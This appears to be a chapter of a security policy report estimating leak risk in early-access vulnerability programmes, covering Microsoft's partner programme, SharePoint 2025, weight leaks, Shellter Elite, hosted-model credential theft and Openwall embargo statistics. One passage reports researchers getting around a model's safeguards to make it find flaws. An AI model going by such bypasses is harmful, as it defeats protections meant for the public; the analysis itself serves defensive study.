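Accounts of the notice periods differ. The Wire China reported in 2025 that most partners got notice 24 hours ahead and a smaller, vetted group up to two weeks ahead, while The Morning Telegraph reported five days for the smaller group. Both may be right, because Microsoft sent notices 14 days, five days and one day before the SharePoint patch, which suggests three tiers. The lowest tier now gets six hours' notice.

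The programme's one confirmed breach dates from 2012. That March, exploit code for a flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance, appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own test data in the code. Microsoft announced in *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) that it had found a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, in breach of its confidentiality agreement. The company expelled DPTech and said it had tightened its controls, without giving details.

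A second suspicion arose in 2021, when a Chinese group called Hafnium and other state-linked hackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server. According to The Wire China, which cites Bloomberg, Microsoft looked into whether two Chinese partners had leaked information, but it never named them publicly.

Microsoft has also removed Chinese partners for reasons unrelated to leaks. Huawei left the programme in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020, after the US government put export controls on them.

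Expulsion is a weak punishment. A company that loses its membership gets its information a little later than its competitors, but it can still sell its products and study each patch once it is public. Experts quoted by The Wire China thought that tougher penalties would have to come from the US government. Confidentiality agreements also can't override a recipient's domestic law. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours excluding Chinese companies, cites a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. A partner that refused to assist them would risk breaking that law.

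### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

The third case is the best documented. The notice dates come from Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, as reported in Outlook Business's *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrates a SharePoint exploit at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin |
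| 24 June | First notice to partners |
| 3 July | Second notice |
| 7 July | Third notice, and the earliest exploitation that Microsoft has seen |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which turns out to be incomplete |
| 18 July | The security company Eye Security sees large-scale attacks |
| 20–21 July | Microsoft releases emergency fixes |

Most of the damage could have happened without a leak. Attackers compromised more than 400 servers, but large-scale exploitation only became visible ten days after the first patch. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that those attacks used a variant of flaws that the patch had only partly fixed. By then, anyone could have studied the patch and looked for what it had missed. The attacks of 7 July are the reason to suspect a leak, because the patch wasn't yet public.

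Childs thinks a leak from the programme is the most likely explanation for those. He knows the programme well because Trend Micro is a member. But Trend Micro also runs Pwn2Own, so it had details of the flaw itself and has an interest in the leak having come from elsewhere.

The timing suggests that the programme leaked, but it is not conclusive. About 53 days passed between the contest and the patch, and partners had information for the last 14 of them. Suppose that attackers working from a partner's notice were equally likely to strike on any of those 14 days, and attackers with another source on any of the 53. An attack on 7 July is then 53/14, or about 3.8, times as likely if the programme leaked than if the attackers had another source. An initial estimate of 50% for the chance of a programme leak would rise to about 79%, and an initial estimate of 10% would rise to about 30%.

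The true ratio could be higher, because attackers who know when a patch is coming have a reason to use their exploit just before its release. But Microsoft releases its regular patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so outsiders could also have guessed the date. Microsoft first saw an attack on 7 July, but if attacks began unnoticed before 24 June, the partners' notices can't have caused them.

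At least three Chinese groups used the flaw at about the same time, which suggests a common source rather than separate discoveries. The source could have been a partner, a broker, someone at Microsoft, or someone who obtained the contest entry. Childs also noted that the exploit bypassed the patch released the next day. Attackers could have achieved this by seeing details of the fix or by finding a related flaw on their own.

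If a partner did leak, it was probably one in the earlier tiers. A company that first heard on 7 July would have had a few hours at most to pass the information on, and the hackers would have had to build an exploit and attack on the same day. Microsoft hasn't said which Chinese companies, if any, got the earlier notices, so the total of 19 Chinese partners is a poor guide to how many could have been responsible.

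The public evidence from 2025 consists almost entirely of timing, whereas investigators in 2012 had the leaked code itself. Raywood found in *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access* that Microsoft had released no details of its investigation when it announced changes to the programme in August 2025. No public finding since then appears to have identified a leaker.

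### Microsoft's response

Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", as its spokesperson David Cuddy put it. The change took effect in July 2025, according to Windows Central (2025). *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that these companies now get general written descriptions. FDD describes a stricter limit, under which Chinese partners get no technical information about a flaw until hackers are exploiting it.

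A company can reasonably reduce a risk without having found a culprit, so the decision doesn't confirm that China was passing partners' information to its hackers, although FDD says it appears to. For the same reason, the decision wasn't an admission that the programme had caused the SharePoint attacks.

If the government is the main worry, changing the rules for a whole country makes more sense than expelling one company. The change doesn't stop a recipient from reporting to the government, but it makes the report less useful. A description still gives a skilled attacker somewhere to start, so the benefit depends on how long it takes to turn the description into a working exploit.

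Read literally, Cuddy's wording could cover every EU member state, because companies there now have to report some flaws to their governments too. But the EU duty falls on the manufacturer, so an EU partner doesn't have to report what Microsoft tells it about Windows. If attackers are exploiting a Windows flaw, Microsoft itself has to report it to the EU. A rule based on what recipients must do with other companies' flaws would reflect the risk better than one based on whether a country has any reporting law.

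### Keeping or excluding foreign recipients

The main argument for keeping Chinese companies in the programme is that their customers run Windows too. Microsoft told The Wire China that it wants customers to have early protection whichever antivirus product they choose. An excluded company can still write its own protection once the patch is public, but its customers lose the head start, which is 24 hours for some partners. That loss used to be modest, but it matters more now that attackers can build an exploit within hours of a patch.

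Adam Kozy, who founded the consultancy SinaCyber, told The Wire China that Chinese members give the US more visibility into what China can do. He didn't explain how. He also complained that there had been little oversight of which partners behaved responsibly. The visibility is presumably limited if Microsoft can't tell which partner leaked.

A stronger argument for giving Chinese companies early access is that Chinese researchers find a lot of flaws. Cary and Del Rosso cite an earlier Atlantic Council study, which found that Chinese companies reported far fewer flaws to foreign vendors after the US put them on a trade blacklist. Cutting ties can therefore leave a vendor with less information about its own products. But the 2021 rule still allows Chinese researchers to report flaws to the product's maker, so companies can do this without early access.

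The case against including Chinese partners rests mainly on the ways information could pass from them to the state, but some of them also have ties to hackers. Former members of an early patriotic hacking group founded NSFOCUS. That background is weak evidence by itself, because security companies everywhere hire former hackers. Mei Danowski, who writes about China's security industry, considers NSFOCUS and another partner, VenusTech, reasonable choices because they are long-established firms with global businesses. A stronger reason for concern is that another partner is a subsidiary of Qi An Xin, which owns 13% of i-Soon, a company that hacks for the state and whose internal data leaked in 2024.

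Microsoft's compromise seems sensible for findings because it keeps Chinese companies involved while giving their government less usable information. Excluding these companies entirely from the earliest tiers would also be easy to justify, because a long embargo leaves much more time for a report to spread. Access to a hosted tool is harder to divide this way, and in June 2026 the US government tried to divide it by nationality.

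### The US export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners on 9 June 2026, alongside its public counterpart, Fable 5. Three days later, it received a US Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

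According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the report's one exploit demonstration. The order had little to do with leaks from the early-access pool, yet it also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

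The order's legal basis was unusual. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Mayer Brown, says the department relied partly on its power to stop exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Regulations tie that power to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software generally wasn't one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government hadn't published it.

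Under the order, anyone running an early-access programme had to consider the nationality of individual users as well as the country of each recipient organisation. The law now treated access by a US bank's foreign engineers as an export, even though the bank itself was domestic. To comply, Anthropic would have needed the nationality of every person with a login, not just a list of member companies by country.

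On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. At the end of June, Anthropic had restored it only for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to restore access for the others, including international members of Glasswing.

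The suspension probably did little to reduce the risk of leaks. The earlier calculation for Glasswing gave a 54% chance of at least one leak over six months, assuming a rate of 1% per recipient per year. Removing all 200 organisations for two weeks would lower that to about 50%. The real reduction was probably smaller, because recipients kept the findings they already had. Meanwhile, defenders lost a tool for finding flaws, and more than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban hindered legitimate work, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

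In the settlement, Anthropic also promised designated US agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and agreed to take part in a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Cyber Security News reports that the letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's commitments as the reason. Anthropic's published commitments don't include handing over every finding, so they are much narrower than China's rule. But government testers and their contractors can leak too, so an organiser should count them among the people with access.

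## Findings, downloadable tools and hosted access

A developer can cancel a leaked login to a hosted model as soon as it learns of the leak, but it can't recover a leaked copy of a downloaded model. The formulas above count each as one leak, so two pools with the same leak probability can differ greatly in how much damage a leak would do.

The *expected harm* combines the number of leaks with the damage each one does:

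expected harm = NλT × h × (D + R).

NλT is the expected number of leaks, D is the average number of days until the owner notices one, R is the number of days from then until the harm ends, and h is the average harm per day. Harm can be measured in any unit, such as the damage one criminal group does in a day, as long as the unit is the same for every option.

| | Finding | Downloaded tool or model | Hosted access |
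|---|---|---|---|
| What leaks | A sentence or a report | A file | A login, key or open session |
| What gives the leak away | Attacks begin | Someone posts or sells the file, or attacks made with it turn up | Logs, bills or a tip-off |
| What ends the harm | Users install the patch | Defences improve, or equally good tools become freely available | The owner withdraws access |
| What the outsider keeps | A way into unpatched systems | A working copy | Anything found or made with the tool |

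### Findings

An engineer can leak a finding in one sentence, for example by telling a friend which part of a program mishandles long file names. Download limits and login records won't prevent or reveal this. The organiser may learn of the leak only when attacks start and, as with SharePoint in 2025, may never find out where the attackers got their information.

However, findings lose their value quickly once a patch exists. If users patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems each week, the harm per day halves each week, and the total harm after the patch equals about 10 days at the full rate (7 divided by ln 2). A finding that leaks halfway through a 14-day embargo would do about 17 days' worth of harm, 7 before the patch and 10 after it. Some of the harm after the patch would have happened without the leak, because any attacker can study the patch.

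An organiser can reduce R by releasing the patch as soon as it learns of a leak. It can also reduce h by sending recipients less detail, as Microsoft did when it withheld exploit code from some partners.

### Copies that escaped through approved recipients

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge. In February 2023, Meta offered researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. It approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a link to the weights appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta started taking requests. The link was to a torrent, which lets people download a file from each other's computers,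 so there was no central copy to remove.

Meta did not name a leaker and doesn't appear to have published the number of approved researchers. In a letter published by the US Senate (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked for that number and whether Meta had considered hosting the model instead. They argued that developers can update and control hosted models more effectively. Meta relied mainly on copyright law to respond to the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes a takedown request against one online repository, which then went offline, but Meta could not remove the torrents.

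The leak was permanent, but three months later the senators could point to only modest harm. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford researchers had built a chatbot on it but soon took it down because it gave wrong answers. The senators also found that LLaMA would write a fake plea for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. For LLaMA, R was practically unlimited, but h seems to have been small. A model that can find and exploit flaws on its own would have a much higher h.

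In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral leaked from a much smaller early-access group. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. Mensch described the recipients only as "a few selected customers". Mistral had finished the main training in September 2023, so the customers can't have had the finished model for much more than four months before the leak.

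The leaked file was a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save space. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from about 140 gigabytes to 35, which makes it easier to smuggle out. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden marker that can help trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from using the file. Mensch didn't ask for the post to be taken down and only suggested that the poster credit Mistral. The model was old by Mistral's standards, but The Decoder reports that in early tests it mostly matched or beat the best model Mistral had released openly.

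Mistral lost material again in May 2026, this time from its own systems. According to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. Admitting fewer customers would not have prevented the theft.

### Shellter Elite

Shellter Elite is a commercial program that helps security testers get their code past antivirus software. Its maker, the Shellter Project, vets its customers. The company released version 11.0 on 16 April 2025. Criminals were using it by 27 April, and someone was offering it for sale on a forum by mid-May, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER*. The leak came from a company that had recently bought licences. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the Shellter Project said its vetting had prevented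 such incidents since February 2023. It doesn't appear to have named the buyer or published how many customers it has.

Elastic, a security company, first noticed suspicious activity on 18 June, 52 days after the earliest known misuse, and published its findings around the start of July. Shellter could identify the customer only after that, using Elastic's samples. Shellter's complaint that Elastic had known for several months is hard to believe, because the leaked version was less than three months old when Elastic published.

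Shellter had good reason to want an earlier warning. SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks* reports that the company would have sent the same customer a new version that was better at evading detection if it hadn't postponed the release for unrelated personal reasons. A longer D can therefore lead to further leaks as well as prolong the first.

Shellter refused to give the customer its next version, but it admitted that the update would not affect the copy criminals already had, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers abuse Shellter Elite after software leak, vendor confirms* (2025). The malicious files that Elastic listed all had the same licence expiry date, 17 April 2026, after which their main functions would stop working. The shared date suggests that the files all came from one leaked copy. Unless the criminals removed the expiry check, they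 could use that copy for about 51 weeks from its first known misuse. If Shellter had been a hosted service, the company could have cut off the customer in early July, after about ten weeks.

Defenders can also make a leaked tool less useful. Elastic released a rule for detecting files made with the leaked copy and a program for extracting the malware hidden inside them. Police can help too, though slowly. Criminals often copy Cobalt Strike, another testing tool. Its developer, Fortra, said a long-running operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency had helped cut the number of copies seen in the wild by 80%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries*.

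Attackers can keep using leaked model weights, but the weights stop giving them an advantage once anyone can download an equally good model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Weights stolen when a leading model is released would therefore give attackers an advantage for about four months, and weights stolen two months later would do so for about two. The gap may be longer for flaw-finding models. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to take 6 to 12 months to match Mythos Preview, and some of those companies won't release their weights.

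### Stolen access to hosted models

The owner of a hosted tool can log requests, limit each user's activity and shut out intruders, but logins are easy to steal and sell. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) warns of underground markets for credentials to hosted models. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that victims' bills can exceed $100,000 in a single day, and The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that they have reached $1 million at some organisations. Resale increases h, because one stolen login can serve many outsiders.

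Victims notice bills of that size, but a spy who wanted a few exploits for one target would use far less computing and could go unnoticed for much longer. So the time it takes to notice ordinary criminals is probably too optimistic a value of D for an early-access programme.

Cancelling a login doesn't recover what an outsider has already learned. Someone with two weeks' access to a flaw-finding model can save its findings and use them for months. PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models* describes distillation, in which a thief collects a hosted model's answers and trains a second model to imitate it. The thief can keep using the imitation after losing access to the original. Distillation usually takes a great many requests, so usage limits should help more against cloning than against the theft of a few findings.

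Logs can reduce the damage from stolen findings. Anthropic could use its 30 days of usage records to review a two-week intrusion, see which flaws the outsiders had found and warn the software's makers. After a two-month intrusion, the first month's records might be gone. But an intruder who reaches the logs gets every finding in them, so keeping them for longer puts more findings at risk.

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that intruders had got in. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they took billing information and customers' secrets, such as the keys that programs use to log in. On 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected this the same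 day, but the intruders had still accessed parts of some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights.

Fireworks could cancel and replace the stolen credentials, but it couldn't recall any weights or data that the intruders had copied. Even a D of less than a day doesn't stop the harm from a leaked copy. Fireworks found no evidence that the intruders had obtained customers' prompts or the models' answers, which its main services don't store by default. A programme that logs prompts and answers to catch misuse doesn't have that protection.

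### More leaks but less harm

Suppose a developer gives 50 recipients a model for a year and can either let them download it or host it. In this example, hosted access leaks four times as often, because stealing a login is easier than copying out the weights. Either kind of leak does one unit of harm per day. A leaked copy does harm for 120 days, roughly the lead that Mozilla estimates. A stolen login does harm for 15 days, because the developer takes 14 days to notice it and one more to shut it off.

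| | Downloaded copies | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate per recipient | 1% a year | 4% a year |
| Expected leaks | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one leak | 39% | 86% |
| Days until noticed (D) | 14 | 14 |
| Further days until the harm ends (R) | 106 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 60 | 30 |

Hosting more than doubles the chance of a leak but halves the expected harm, from 60 units to 30. This comparison slightly overstates the harm from downloadable copies, because once the weights are on a public forum, a second leak of the same file adds almost nothing. If only the first leak counts, the expected harm from copies falls to about 47, which is still well above the figure for hosting. Assuming equal harm per day understates the harm from copies, since thousands of people can use a file posted in public. If a leaked copy does five units of harm a day instead of one, the expected harm from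 copies rises from 60 to 300.

The advantage of hosting depends on noticing stolen logins quickly. If they last 30 days on average, hosting does as much harm as downloadable copies, and if they last 60 days, it does twice as much. The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 kept access for two to three weeks, so 30 days is plausible. The advantage also disappears if the findings an outsider takes away do as much harm as another 15 days of access. Noticing leaks after 7 days instead of 14 cuts the hosted figure from 30 to 16, but the figure for copies stays at 60 because the developer can't recall them.

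Developers can also limit the harm from leaks that nobody notices by making API keys expire, as Anthropic does after seven days. A key stolen at a random point in that week works for three and a half days on average, so if all the hosted leaks were stolen keys, the expected harm would fall from 30 to at most 7. The limit fails if the intruder is still inside the recipient's systems and can steal the next key too.

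Shellter's licence date did the same job for a downloaded program, but over a year instead of a week. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard that would lock model weights to approved hardware. If it worked as intended, a stolen file would be useless elsewhere. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. For now, developers should therefore still assume that leaked weights will run anywhere.

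## Estimating leak rates from real programmes

Most of the examples so far use a leak rate of 1% per recipient per year. To measure the real λ, we would need a programme that publishes how many findings it shared, how long each one stayed secret and which ones leaked. Few programmes publish any of this. The best public record comes from Openwall's linux-distros list and its companion list for other operating systems, because Openwall logs the dates of every report sent to either one.

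### How the list tries to prevent leaks

Anyone who reports a flaw to the list has to propose a date for making it public, at most 14 days ahead. Openwall prefers embargoes of less than seven days and considers one day a reasonable minimum.

Other rules limit how many people know. A member may tell only colleagues on its distribution's own team who need the information to fix the flaw or, in rare cases, to protect the distribution's most essential infrastructure. Those colleagues must first agree to the same terms. Members may not even hint at a flaw to anyone else, including customers and the rest of the company. An internal bug tracker open to all staff would break the rules, as the private list's founder, Solar Designer (2017), confirmed on oss-security, the public list where findings appear once an embargo ends.

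New members join after a public discussion. An applicant needs at least a year's record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in oss-security from another organisation, has to vouch for one of the applicant's staff. Openwall subscribes named individuals and encrypts every message to each person's own key. But it can't encrypt subject lines, and one report in May 2026 had the subject "Dirty Frag: Universal LPE on all major Linux distributions". LPE (local privilege escalation) lets an ordinary user take over the machine.

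A member that leaks information must urgently tell the reporter and the list. It must then investigate, report how far the information spread and explain how it will prevent another leak.

These rules are stricter than those of many programmes, and the members are used to embargoes. A leak rate from this list therefore probably underestimates the rate for a pool that admits newcomers quickly.

### What 218 embargoes show

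Openwall logged 79 reports in 2025 and 139 in the first ten months of 2026, about twice the monthly rate. The embargo lengths below run from the private report to the posting on oss-security.

| | 2025 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 79 | 139 |
| Mean embargo | 6.95 days | 8.62 days |
| Median embargo | 6.99 days | 6.73 days |
| Longest embargo | 20.16 days | 57.65 days |
| Public about a day or more ahead of plan | 1 | 5 |

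The mean is higher in 2026 because of seven entries of more than three weeks, so it doesn't show that people are keeping flaws secret for longer. Two of the seven are for flaws that had become public elsewhere within 12 days. One is for a report that its reporter withdrew, and the longest is for a report described in the eventual public posting as "AI slop". The other three were published between three and just over five weeks after their planned dates, perhaps because nobody remembered to post them. Without these seven entries, the mean is 6.95 days, the same as in 2025.

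Comparing the planned dates with the actual ones gives six findings that came out early:

| Finding | List told | Planned date | Public | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux | 23 December 2025 | 6 January | 28 December | Not stated |
| Dirty Frag, in the Linux kernel | 7 May 2026 | 12 May | 7 May | An outsider published an exploit |
| A permission check in the Linux kernel | 14 May | 20 May | 15 May | Not stated |
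| A tool in uutils, a rewrite of basic Unix commands | 19 August | 26 August | 20 August | Already public elsewhere |
| PHP | 19 October | 22 October | 21 October | Word got out |
| Compromised certificates at eMudhra | 19 October | 2 November | 20 October | Not stated |

A Linux networking flaw also came out a day early in April 2025, but its fix had been public for more than two weeks, so the table leaves out this case.

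Six cases out of 218 is 2.8%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be between 1% and 6%. The increase from one case in 2025 to five in 2026 may also be luck. If the rate had stayed the same, there would be about a 30% chance of at least five of the six cases falling in 2026.

Five of the six findings became public within two days of being shared with the list. The first two days make up only about a quarter of the time that findings spent under embargo, so if early publication were equally likely at any moment, the chance that at least five of the six would come that early would be under 1%. This seems to support including the one-off handover risk, q.

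But these flaws may have reached the list when their secrecy was already close to ending. The PHP team notified the list near the end of a ten-week embargo. When Dirty Frag reached the list, part of its fix was already in public code. We therefore can't estimate q from Openwall's dates.

### The rule of three

None of the six cases is clearly a leak by a list member, and no member appears to have admitted one on oss-security during these 22 months. Even if members leaked nothing in that period, the underlying leak rate could be well above zero.

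If each of n reports has the same independent probability p of leaking, the chance that none leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to exp(−np). Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 2.996, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 218 reports, the upper bound is about 1.4% per report. Dividing that by the two lists' 24 members in July 2025 gives 0.06% per member per report.

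That is somewhat below the 0.1% that CERT/CC used as an illustration. If 0.1% were right for this list, we would expect 5.2 leaks from 24 members and 218 reports, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.5%.

We can also express the bound as an annual rate. Excluding the seven very long entries, findings spent about 1,470 days, or 4.0 years, under embargo. With 24 members, that is 97 recipient-years, so the bound is 3 divided by 97, or 3.1% per member per year. The 1% rate used in earlier examples fits the record, since it would have produced about one leak on average, with a 38% chance of none. A rate of 0.1% also fits, but 10% does not, because it would have produced nearly ten leaks.

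These calculations treat every report as a separate secret. An intruder in a member's mailbox could read every report that arrives there, so for that kind of breach we should count years of membership instead. Twenty-four members over 22 months make 44 member-years, and the upper bound rises to 6.8% a year.

The reports aren't fully independent either. In April 2026, the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, sent the list six flaws in six messages within a minute, and Openwall counted them as six reports. In June, the project sent 18 flaws in a single message, which counted as one report. A member who mishandled one of the April messages would probably have mishandled all six. The list therefore had fewer than 218 independent chances to leak, and the bound should be a little higher than 1.4%.

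The organiser of a new programme can learn very little about its leak rate this way. Fifty recipients over eight weeks make 7.7 recipient-years, so if none of them leaks, the organiser can conclude only that the rate is probably below 39% per recipient per year. Lowering that bound to 0.1% a year would take 200 recipients and 15 years without a leak.

Microsoft's partner programme offers a rough comparison, with one confirmed breach and two suspected leaks in about 18 years. If it had 100 partners throughout, the confirmed breach alone would give a rate of 0.06% per partner per year. But many partners hold each finding for a day or less, so a year of membership there involves much less time holding secrets.

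### Quiet leaks and long embargoes

All of these bounds assume that somebody would have noticed a leak. If only a fraction d of leaks becomes known, the upper bound is 3/(nd) instead of 3/n. If d is one in four, the bound is 5.5% per report, or about 12% per member per year, and the list's record no longer rules out even a 10% annual rate.

We can't estimate d from Openwall's figures, because a member that leaks has to inform the reporter and the private list, but not the public. Openwall meant to publish the private messages after a delay but hadn't set this up when it wrote the policy, so a member could have admitted a leak without outsiders hearing of it.

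Thefts are even harder to count, because the member may not know that one has happened. Misuse of Shellter went unnoticed for 52 days, and Mozilla's intruder for at least a year, both far longer than a seven-day embargo. Once the patch is out, an attack using stolen information looks the same as one by someone who studied the patch. For quiet thefts during short embargoes, d could be close to zero, and a clean record would then be almost no evidence that thefts are rare.

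Openwall's log also covers mostly short embargoes. Solar Designer (2023) explained that vendors may keep flaws in processor designs secret for 3 to 12 months or longer, but that these flaws almost never reached the list, and never more than 14 days before publication. Zenbleed, a processor flaw disclosed in 2023, reached the list two days before publication.

This makes it hard to apply the list's record to a programme that lasts for months. If leaks come mainly from the handover, the bound of 1.4% per finding also holds for a 90-day embargo. If they build up steadily at the 3.1% annual bound, 24 recipients would have a 17% chance of a leak over 90 days, which is twelve times as high. The record of short embargoes fits both possibilities.

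### Dirty Frag

Even when a secret becomes public early, it can be hard to tell whether somebody leaked it. The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported the Dirty Frag vulnerability to the Linux kernel's maintainers on 30 April 2026. On 7 May he told the linux-distros list and asked for a five-day embargo. Someone published an exploit the same day, and Kim released his own exploit and a full description four hours after his message to the list. The Record's *Dirty Frag* described a collapsed embargo and quoted Kim's statement that "an unrelated third party" had published the exploit. Nobody had yet identified the third party.

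Going by the dates alone, we would suspect the list. Around 20 distributions had just received the flaw, and an exploit appeared within hours.

That evening, a developer who goes by SiCk gave a different explanation in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026). He wrote that he had built his exploit from a fix that a kernel developer had already put in a public code repository. Another researcher had publicly pointed out that the fix resembled Copy Fail, a serious kernel flaw from the previous week. SiCk said he had never had contact with anyone covered by the embargo and hadn't known the planned date.

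SiCk had an interest in denying a leak, but there is good reason to believe him. The fix was public. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, his exploit used only one of the two flaws that make up Dirty Frag, while somebody working from Kim's report would presumably have had both. SiCk also told iTnews that he hadn't used AI to find the flaw.

His statement covers only his own exploit, which he described as "at least one of the public artifacts", so it doesn't prove that nobody on the list leaked anything. But the public fix explains what happened without a leak, so Dirty Frag shouldn't count as one when we estimate λ.

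The case also shows a weakness in the list's rules. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once a fix is in a public repository, but it makes exceptions for some kernel fixes that don't look like security fixes. An exception gives distributions time to prepare, but it works only if no outsider recognises what the fix is for. James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, welcomed SiCk's correction partly because it showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

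### How word of the PHP flaws got out

In October 2026, people passed on a secret about flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying flaw |
| 24 August | Another security firm, Wiz, reports a further way to attack it |
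| 16 October | A researcher tells the software company Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
| 17 October | Chainguard gets the full details; the first known exploitation attempt takes place |
| 19 October | The linux-distros list hears about the flaws |
| 20 October | Word gets out |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes fixed versions |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The PHP project releases its patches, a day ahead of plan |

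The August dates come from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), and the account of Chainguard's discovery comes from its chief executive, Dan Lorenc.

Many organisations had to know, including Linux distributions such as Debian and Red Hat. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the PHP team also gave early notice to companies such as Cloudflare, whose firewalls could protect sites that were slow to patch. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts with which the PHP team had no direct contact. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, put the total at close to 100 vendors.

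The secret leaked in several places on 20 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) lists an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News, a screenshot of an exploit tool credited to Calif and a short video of the exploit in use. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws and acknowledged that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday".

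One person who posted on Hacker News later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user had heard about the flaws from a contact, wanted to warn other people who run PHP and didn't know about any embargo. So the information had passed at least one step beyond the pool without the embargo terms. Openwall's rule that people must accept the terms before hearing the secret addresses this problem, but it binds only people who got the information through the list.

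The PHP case also shows that leaks aren't independent. If each vendor leaked independently at CERT/CC's rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 vendors would have only about a 1 in 6,500 chance of three or more leaks, but this case had at least three in a single day. Once part of the story was public, others had less reason to stay quiet, so one leak made the next more likely.

Chainguard's early release is harder to classify. According to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), Lorenc said Chainguard released early because it had found the flaw easily, much of the story was already public, and other companies in the group had reported seeing attacks. He also argued that disclosure guidelines allow early release once attacks begin. Adermann replied that the companies had seen only failed attempts and that Chainguard had acted without telling the PHP team. Lorenc said he had notified the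 group immediately.

Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong, because someone is always probing, so reports of probing could end any embargo. That seems right, especially with the official release only hours away. Anyone could have compared Chainguard's fixed version with the old one while most distributions were still preparing their own fixes.

Chainguard had the details two days before the list received them, so its release doesn't show that a list member leaked them. Counting it as a leak anyway would give one leak in 218 reports and raise the upper bound from 1.4% to 2.2%.

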